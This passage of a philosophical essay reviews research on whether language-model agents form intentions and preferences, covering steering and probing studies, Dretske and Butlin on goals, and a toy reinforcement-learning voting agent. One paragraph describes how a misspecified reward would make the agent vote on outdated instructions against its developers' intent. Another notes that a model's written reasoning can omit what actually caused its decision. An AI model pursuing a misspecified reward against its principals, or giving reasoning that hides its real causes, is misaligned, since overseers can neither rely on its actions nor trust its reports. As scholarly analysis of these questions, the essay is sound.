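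In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze in which it had to collect a key and open a door. At many points in its reasoning before each move, they interrupted a copy of the run and made the model choose immediately. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the move it went on to make in the uninterrupted run had an average probability of 0.35, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four directions. In the last quarter, the average was 0.92.

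The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. When the model also stated its choice in writing, the preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. The second half of the reasoning therefore had little effect on the choice, but the first half seems to have been real deliberation. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports a similar pattern when models solve mathematics problems. The models often consider one or more other answers before they reach a point after which further reasoning makes no difference to the answer.

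Okcu and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning itself affected the model's choice of move. When they gave the model the description of one situation and the reasoning from another, it favoured the move that matched the reasoning. In another test, they added one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. This always changed the preferred move when the model's probability for its eventual move was below 0.7, and changed it in 62.5 per cent of cases when that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6 per cent of cases.

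### When written deliberation makes a difference

A network does a fixed amount of calculation before it produces its first token. If that is enough to answer the question, researchers can often read the answer from the network at that point, and the reasoning mostly follows the choice. Otherwise, the model has to write down intermediate results and work from them. This explains why Cox's probes did worst on logic. It also fits the behavior of Mendi and Bent's model, which chose to speak almost every time when it answered without reasoning, whether or not speaking was appropriate. Training can move the decision earlier, as it did in the copy that learned to answer at once.

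But reasoning that a model doesn't need can still control what it does. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared models that turn camera images into driving decisions and that shared a design but had different amounts of relevant training. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the weakest one's score for choosing a direction rose from 63.73 to 68.89 per cent, but the most specialised one's score fell from 73.49 to 72.14 per cent.

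Replacing the specialised version's reasoning with an unrelated passage, while leaving the image the same, lowered its score to 11.84 per cent. Reversing words such as "left" and "right" in its original reasoning instead lowered the score to 16.80 per cent. The model could perform well from the image without the reasoning, yet it followed the reasoning when it was present. On a second task, plotting a path to a target, the unrelated passage raised the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. How much the reasoning controls what the model does therefore depends on the kind of act as well as on the model.

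Lin and colleagues also trained a version to decide first and explain afterwards. It scored 74.50 per cent, slightly better than either alternative. Its training differed as well as the order, so the result doesn't prove that the order alone caused the improvement. In this version, though, the explanation cannot have influenced the decision, because the model had already output the decision before it began the explanation.

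The wording of the voting agent's instructions could affect when it settles what it will do. If it is instructed to check for new instructions before every vote, its first calculation alone may make a tool call nearly certain. If it has to work out whether an old instruction covers an amended motion, its choice is more likely to depend on what it writes.

### Does the state make a difference?

The best evidence that an internal state controls a tool call comes from a simpler setting. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) switched off Qwen3-8B's reasoning, so that its first token showed whether it was calling a tool. They collected pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function and answered in text when asked to "discuss" it. They calculated the average difference in activation between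 the requests in 300 such pairs, at one layer, just before the first token.

They then tested this direction on 200 new pairs, changing the activation only at that layer and position. Adding the direction produced a tool call for every "discuss" request, and subtracting it removed the call from every "write" request. These perfect results are partly explained by the choice of pairs, which included only those where the verb made a difference. In long conversations about telephone services, with many tools available, adding the same direction produced a call in 70 per cent of cases where the model would otherwise have answered in text. Subtracting it prevented 36.7 per cent of calls. Random directions of the same size changed at most 1.5 per cent of decisions.

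This is close to the test for a difference-making cause. The call usually happens when the state is present and often doesn't happen when it is absent. The state is also high-level in the sense that mattered for the voter's intention. Many different detailed activations can share the direction, because it is an average over hundreds of requests. The direction also worked for web searches, database queries and emails. These results are evidence for part of List's condition of causal control, which requires a system's beliefs, desires or intentions to make the difference to its acts.

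The experiment does not show that the state is an intention. An intention to fetch the owner's instructions would normally influence which tool the agent chose, what it asked for and what it did if the first attempt failed, but Gong and colleagues tested only whether the model started a call. Their other results suggest that the state is more like a switch, because instructions on how to format a tool call created a strong tendency to make one, and verbs such as "discuss" suppressed it. In Cox's experiments, the directions often seemed to represent general ideas such as "impossible", which would make them closer to judgements about the question than to plans to give an answer.

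Strong steering can also change behaviour just by disrupting the network. Cox and colleagues had another model classify the reasoning behind steered answers, and it labelled 108 of a random sample of 200 as containing both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. Even in Gong's experiment, a random direction at one and a half times the usual strength stopped 16.2 per cent of tool calls on one set of requests, while the real direction stopped all of them. Experiments therefore need to compare the real direction with random ones and report the difference in effect.

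### States that researchers can read but the model may not use

In other experiments, researchers could read information about a model's choice from its activations but could rarely change the choice by steering them. Okcu and colleagues could estimate from gpt-oss-20b's activations how settled its choice of move was, but steering towards a particular move succeeded in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as with a random direction. The reading and the steering targeted slightly different things, since activations can encode how certain a model is without encoding what it is certain about. Replacing the whole activation over the last 12 tokens of reasoning redirected up to 20.8 per cent of moves, far fewer than adding a single sentence could.

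*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports that experimenters could read a fact about an agent's situation from certain directions in its activations. Changing the activations along those directions had almost no effect on the command the agent gave, so the fact in that form did little to determine what the agent did. Changing them along a direction taken from the command itself had most of the possible effect.

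Some language models do part of their reasoning in activations rather than in words. *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that probes could read task information from this reasoning, but that steering it had little effect on what the models then wrote.

Failing to steer a model by changing an internal state doesn't prove that the model ignores that state, because the experimenters may have changed it in the wrong way. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) handles this problem well. Before testing their main idea, the experimenters checked whether their method could change an answer just before the model gave it. The method changed none of the 400 answers. They had agreed in advance to treat the experiment as uninterpretable if this check failed, so they drew no conclusion about cause either way.

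### Comparison with the brain studies

| Study | What the researchers read | What they compared it with | Whether they changed the internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libet | Scalp activity before a movement | No trials without a movement | No |
| Fried | Single neurons before a reported decision | Earlier activity in the same trial | No |
| Schultze-Kraft | Scalp activity during the duel | Red lights at random times | Only indirectly, through the light |
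| Jeay-Bizot | Scalp activity before a button press | Waits that ended without a press | No |
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Activations before reasoning | Runs without a tool call | Yes, with an unrelated direction as a check |
| Cox and colleagues | Activations before reasoning | Questions that received the opposite answer | Yes, with random directions as a check |
| Mendi and Bent | Activations before, during and after reasoning | Opposite decisions and the text alone | Only indirectly, through the written reasoning |
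| Gong and colleagues | Activations before the first token | Requests that differed in one verb | Yes, with random directions as a check |

Unlike most of the brain studies, the language-model studies all include cases in which the act did not happen. But those cases usually began with different requests, so a probe could succeed by recognising the kind of request. Jeay-Bizot's two kinds of trial also began differently, but a probe that reads every number in an activation is much more likely than scalp recordings to pick up such a difference. Comparing the probe's predictions with predictions made from the text alone is therefore more important in model studies than a similar check is in brain studies.

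The greatest advantage of the model experiments is that researchers can change the state itself. In the duel, the experimenters could only show people a red light and see whether they stopped. Adding a sentence to a model's reasoning is a similar test, and it also showed that a preference may still be reversible after researchers can detect it. Okcu and colleagues found no sharp limit like the last 200 milliseconds in the duel, since one sentence often reversed even a preference that was almost certain.

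Libet had to rely on people's reports of when they felt the urge to move. A model's written reasoning is also a kind of report on how it reached its decision, and steering shows that this report can omit a cause that changed the decision. The researchers knew about the cause because they had added it themselves, so they did not have to trust the report.

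## Can an artificial agent be motivated?

An internal state can make a language model call a tool without the model wanting anything, just as a thermostat's internal state can turn on the heating. When we say that the voter was motivated to raise her arm, we mean more than that an internal state caused the movement. But "motivated" has several senses, and an artificial agent could be motivated in one sense and not in another.

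### Pursuit, inner goals and caring

In the weakest sense, a system is motivated if it behaves as if it is pursuing a goal. Suppose the file with the owner's instructions is missing. The voting agent searches her email, then writes to her assistant, and stops once it has the instructions. The evidence that a system is pursuing a goal is that it reaches the same end by different routes, even when it has to give something up to do so. People see goals very easily, so a casual impression isn't enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency notes that we tend to interpret even the interactions of animated objects in terms of desires and intentions.

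In a stronger sense, a motivated system has an inner goal, a state that represents an outcome and drives behaviour towards it. A system can pursue an outcome without such a state. According to the same entry, drives, simpler mechanisms that need not represent anything, sometimes explain an animal's behaviour as well as desires do. To find an inner goal, researchers have to identify the state and change it. If they changed the voting agent's goal from following its owner's wishes to defeating the motion, the agent should look for different information and respond differently to obstacles. The steering experiments on tool calls tested much less than this.

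For Dennett, something is an intentional system if its behavior can be successfully predicted by attributing beliefs and desires to it, so an agent may only have to pursue a goal to count as motivated. Most defenders of the causal theory of action require an inner goal, because a desire can't cause a movement unless the agent really has it.

In the strongest sense, a motivated system cares about the outcome. The voter cares whether the motion passes and will be disappointed if it fails. A language model's behaviour is poor evidence that it cares, because it has learned from many human descriptions of disappointment and can write another whether or not anything matters to it. To tell whether a model cares, we would need a theory of what caring is, and then evidence that the model has what the theory requires.

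### Triggering and structuring causes

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske tried to show how the meaning of an internal state could help explain what a body does. He distinguished a triggering cause, which makes something happen now, from a structuring cause, which is the reason the trigger has that effect and not another. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), he uses the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause that makes the cursor move, while the hardware and the program are the structuring causes.

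The chair's call triggers activity in the voter's brain, which triggers the movement of her arm. A physiologist can describe this without mentioning what any brain state means. Dretske thought a brain state's meaning helps explain why *that* state came to produce *that* movement.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates the idea with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. A state of the bird's visual system occurs when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at one, finds it tasty, and forms a connection between the state and pecking, partly because the state correlates with red pellets. According to Dretske, the state has become a belief that there are red pellets ahead, and what the belief is about helps to explain the pecking. A thermostat has no beliefs in this sense, because somebody else connected its sensor to the heating.

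Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, objects that the state becomes a belief, and so gets its meaning, only by coming to cause pecking. Its meaning therefore can't explain why it came to cause pecking. The earlier correlation with red pellets explains that. This is a good objection to the claim that meaning itself is a structuring cause. But the explanation still depends on how the state was related to the world, which a description of the nerves and muscles leaves out.

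Ludwig's other main objection is that a belief doesn't lead to one fixed kind of behaviour. If the voter believes a colleague has insulted her, she may answer back, plan revenge or do nothing, depending on what else she believes and wants. It is hard to see how rewarding particular movements could give a state such a flexible role. Dretske's account therefore works best for simple learners.

### A small agent that learns from reward

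Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving it a number, the reward, after it acts. The system adjusts itself to get more reward over time. Suppose a simple program votes for its owner. When a motion arrives, a flag in its memory shows whether its stored instructions are out of date. Voting immediately earns a reward of 1 if the instructions are current, but only 0.2 if they are out of date. Fetching new instructions earns nothing, but the program can then follow them when it votes and earn 1.

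The program keeps a value for each action in each situation. All the values start at zero. After each action, it applies a rule called Q-learning:

new value = old value + *α*(*R* + *γV* − old value).

*R* is the reward it has just received, and *V* is the value of the best action now available, or zero if the round is over. The learning rate, *α*, is 0.5 here, and *γ*, which makes later rewards count for less, is 0.9.

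Suppose the flag is on and the program tries fetching. It receives no reward, and the value of voting on new instructions is still zero, so the value of fetching doesn't change. It then votes, receives a reward of 1, and raises the value of that vote to 0.5. In the next round, fetching leads to an action worth 0.5, so the value of fetching rises to 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225.

| After round | Value of fetching | Value of voting on new instructions |
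|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Many more | close to 0.9 | close to 1 |

With the flag on, the value of answering at once cannot exceed 0.2. The value of fetching passes 0.2 at the end of the second round, so a program that picks the action with the highest value will fetch from the third round onwards. With the flag off, the program will eventually learn to answer at once, because answering at once is worth 1 and fetching is worth 0.9.

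A motion arriving while the flag is on triggers the fetching. The earlier rewards are structuring causes, because they are why the flag leads to fetching and not to an immediate answer. What the flag indicated also made a difference, as Dretske's account requires. If the flag had come on at random, the program would have learned the same values for both settings, and the flag would not have influenced what the program did.

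### Does the agent want the reward?

As Ludwig explains, Dretske identifies a pure desire for something with a tendency to form connections between states and movements when the movements lead to that thing. Developers often stop a system's learning once it performs well enough. On Dretske's account, the program would then lose the desire, even though it would still fetch the thing exactly as before. His definition therefore seems to describe what a system can learn from better than it describes what the system wants.

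We can test what motivates the program by making its goal worthless. Suppose voting on new instructions no longer earns anything, and someone resets the value of that vote to zero. The value of fetching is still 0.9. If the program is still learning, it will fetch three more times, as the value falls to 0.45, 0.225 and 0.1125, before it switches to answering at once. If it has stopped learning, it will keep fetching forever. This behaviour is more like a habit than a desire for what fetching brings.

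Other learning systems look ahead. Butlin describes one called R-Max, which stores a table of what each action leads to and another of the rewards to expect. It calculates the consequences of possible sequences of actions and begins the best one. If someone changed the relevant entry in the reward table, it would stop fetching immediately. Such a system represents reward as something its actions can bring about, which makes it a better candidate for wanting reward.

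Many neural networks have no such table. In the talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin considers a network whose weights are adjusted according to the reward only after it produces an output. The reward can't affect how the network processed that input. It changes what the network will do later, but the network need not represent the reward. For such a system, reward is a structuring cause, and we need separate evidence about what, if anything, the system wants.

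### When learning gives a system goals

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions for agency are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to label pictures of pandas because certain patterns of activity inside it correlated with pandas. It meets Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

AlexNet's labels did not affect which picture came next. Butlin proposes that an agent's learning must take account of how its outputs change its later inputs, and must work to increase some kind of feedback over a series of interactions. The small voting program qualifies because it learned to fetch because fetching led to a later reward. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best generally doesn't qualify, because pulling a lever leaves it facing the same machines.

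Butlin uses an analogy from biology to connect this kind of learning with goals. On a common view, the heart's function is to pump blood because hearts exist today as a result of pumping blood in the past. Learning also preserves features because of their effects. Butlin argues that when learning preserves actions because of what they contribute to a whole sequence, the system itself has a goal, and its actions can succeed or fail by that standard.

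A language model trained only to predict text fails the test, because its predictions during training don't affect the text it sees next. A model seems to pass if developers train it further on tasks with many steps and reward it for the result, because its outputs then affect its later inputs and the reward depends on the whole sequence.

Butlin's account makes agency depend on a system's history. Suppose engineers train a second program to copy everything the small voting program does, without giving it any rewards. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, even though it behaves the same way, because its training would count a foolish action as correct if the original had performed it. But if the copy contained the same values and used them in the same way, changing them would have the same effects in both programs, so it would be strange to say that only one of them had an inner goal.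 The account is therefore more convincing about where goals can come from than about which systems have them.

Although the developers chose the rewards, it would be odd to say that the goal was only theirs. Nobody told the program to fetch when the flag was on, and its goal can conflict with the developers' goal. If they had carelessly set the reward for a quick answer at 0.95, the program would have learned to vote on outdated instructions, since 0.95 is more than 0.9, and the developers would not have wanted that. Whether the program could care about the goal is a further question.

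### Parrots and beliefs

An inner goal guides behaviour only in combination with beliefs about how to reach it. In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot", meaning that it strings words together using statistics about how people combine them, without any reference to meaning. If that is right, a language model has no beliefs about the world, and its statements about goals are empty.

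Levinstein and Herrmann (2025), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that training a system to predict text doesn't rule out beliefs, because keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict what people will write. Evolution similarly favoured animals that reproduced, and accurate beliefs helped some of them do it. A description of a particular model's training therefore can't settle whether it has beliefs, so the model itself has to be investigated.

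They were just as critical of two proposed methods for detecting beliefs in a model's activations, which failed to generalise in basic ways, for example to sentences containing "not". A probe that separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Spain" but fails on "Paris is not in Spain" is probably detecting something other than belief. The parrot objection fails as a general argument, but refuting it doesn't show that any model has beliefs.

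### Preferences in what models choose

Many researchers have asked language models what they prefer. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, instead made 20 models do the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Among tasks with the same length of output, the models generally chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

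In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, and favoured explaining concepts. A typical model would pick its favourite type of question over its least favourite about 97 per cent of the time. More capable models had more consistent preferences, with fewer cases of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

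These are stable tendencies to choose, which is all that Wang and colleagues mean by "preferences". They don't show that the models find alphabetical sorting boring. A model might choose the shorter list because it is more likely to sort that list correctly. Wang and colleagues suggest that training objectives don't easily explain many of the preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. If that is right, developers didn't deliberately train those preferences into the models, although the models could have picked them up from human writing.

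Other studies found less stability. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a model's choices can change with the order of the options, how the model is asked and the character it is playing. Models' stated preferences are also an imperfect guide to what they do. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred models' preferences from their choices between actions with uncertain outcomes. These inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

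A preference is better evidence of motivation if the agent still acts on it when it must give something up. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), three Anthropic models chose between themes. Without costs or rewards, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose Theme A 26 per cent of the time on average, Claude Opus 4 chose it 42 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 chose it 55 per cent of the time. People usually buy less of something as its price rises. But when the experimenters introduced costs and rewards in coins, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 kept choosing Theme A about 25 per cent of the time. They may have preferred it strongly enough to pay for it, or the coins may have mattered little to them.

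### Preferences that don't make models try harder

If the voter wants the motion to pass, she will probably work harder on a speech that could help it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether language models also work harder for outcomes they prefer. Seven models first made many choices between outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. The choices were so orderly that a single ranking for each model and type of outcome correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices that the experimenters had held back.

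The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The experimenters told each model in the prompt that if its work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking. Other language models judged the results without knowing which outcome the prompt had named. The experimenters also tried other changes to the prompt. The table leaves out ties.

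| First prompt | Second prompt | Judges preferred work from the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome the model ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

Offering a model what it preferred made no detectable difference to the quality of its work. The models could have done better, since they did when the prompt urged them to make an effort. Quality also changed when the outcome at stake was harmful, which shows that stakes could affect it, though models may have learned in training to resist anything harmful.

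The models may not have believed that a sponsor would save any lives, so the experiment doesn't rule out that stakes they take seriously could motivate them. But they could equally have disbelieved the outcomes in the ranking questions, and they still ranked those consistently. The simplest explanation is that the rankings describe only how the models answer a certain kind of question, whereas a desire usually affects other behavior too.

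### A preference inside the network

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for the internal states behind such choices. They had two models choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and scored each task based on how often a model chose it. They then trained a probe to predict the scores from the model's activations. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was about 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B, where 1 would be perfect.

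The researchers also used the probe's direction to steer Gemma's choices. They added it to the activations for one task in a pair and subtracted it from those for the other. At the strongest setting, the model chose the first task about 99 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent when they reversed the direction. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

When Gilg and colleagues instructed the model to play an evil character, the probe scored harmful responses above harmless ones, reversing its earlier ranking. A probe trained on a different network, which encoded only the content of the text, showed no such reversal. The first probe's direction therefore seems to track what the model currently favours, not just the subject of the task.

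This is better evidence of an inner goal than a direction that switches tool calls on, because the same state affects choices between many tasks. But the state represents how favourable an option is, which is not quite the same as representing an outcome and finding ways to bring it about. It is also unclear whose preferences these are. Gilg and colleagues found that different characters partly share the same internal machinery, but found no clear sign of one set of preferences underlying them all.

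### Does caring require feeling?

Functionalists define mental states by what they do. On their view, a system cares about an outcome if it has a state that plays the right part in its attention, effort and reactions to success or failure, whatever the system is made of. This view is attractive because it allows different brains, and perhaps computers, to have the same mental state, which is known as multiple realisation. Researchers can also test whether a system has such a state. Zhou and Ackerman's result, for example, is some evidence that the models didn't care about the outcomes they ranked highly.

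Other philosophers think that nothing can matter to a system that feels nothing. Butlin asks what a system would need, apart from consciousness, for its experiences to feel good or bad. He suggests it would need a state that picks out something present or imagined and motivates a response to it, such as continuing or avoiding it. The state should probably also feed into further thinking rather than directly produce an action.

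The values in the small voting program don't meet this last condition, because they directly select its next action. Butlin compares such outputs to feelings of motivation, not to pleasure or pain. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has a part that evaluates possible future positions. This part is a better candidate, because its evaluations feed into the program's choice of move. But nobody knows whether AlphaGo is conscious, and meeting the other conditions doesn't make it conscious.

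Ordinary people seem to connect free will with feeling. Eddy Nahmias, Corey Hill Allen and Bradley Loveall report two experiments on this in *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience*, edited by Feltz, Missal and Sims (2020). They asked students to imagine robots that look, talk and act just like humans. In the first, with 324 students, students who read about the robots attributed less free will to them than other students attributed to humans who behaved the same way.

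In the second study, some of the 278 students read that the robots really felt pain, saw colours and experienced emotions, while others read that they only appeared to. Students attributed slightly more free will to the robots described as conscious, by an estimated 0.31 points on a seven-point scale, but did not hold them more morally responsible.

The students had also rated whether the robots could feel emotions, including guilt and pride, and whether they could experience things like sounds and smells. Once Nahmias and colleagues controlled for the emotion ratings, describing the robots as conscious made almost no further difference to judgements about free will. The ratings for sounds and smells did not help predict those judgements. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that people think a free agent must be able to care about its choices, and that caring requires emotion.

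The effect of consciousness was small and only just statistically significant. The experimenters didn't vary emotion separately from other kinds of experience, so we can't tell from the ratings whether beliefs about emotion produced the judgements about freedom. In both experiments, it made no detectable difference whether the robots learned from experience or had all their knowledge programmed in. The students therefore gave no sign of sharing Dretske's and Butlin's view that learning is what matters, though a few sentences may not have been enough to change how they pictured robots.

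### Does caring require a living body?

A biological view offers a different reason to doubt that computers care about anything. An animal has to keep finding food and repairing itself, or it will die. Things can therefore be good or bad for it, and its hunger and fear help it to respond. Even a bacterium that swims towards sugar has something at stake in this sense, though it may not represent any goals. A language model doesn't need to win a competition or avoid tedious work to survive, so on this view it could represent goals without having anything at stake.

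Butlin replies that animals' good and bad feelings also concern events outside their own bodies, such as those involved in reproduction. Butlin also argues that conscious experience depends on what happens inside a system, and that a non-living system could copy the internal processes behind those feelings. A defender of the biological view of feeling can answer that these processes include the chemistry of staying alive, which a computer could simulate without having. Nobody has shown which internal processes matter, so Butlin's reply doesn't refute the biological view.

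His point about outside events works better against the claim that every motive must serve a bodily need. The voter may want the motion to pass even if it will take effect only after her death and do nothing for her body. She may be able to care because she has a living body, but it doesn't follow that she can care only about what keeps it alive. Engineers could also build a robot that has to find electricity to keep working. It would then have something like a need, and its search for a socket would be evidence of pursuit, but we still wouldn't know whether running out of power mattered to it.
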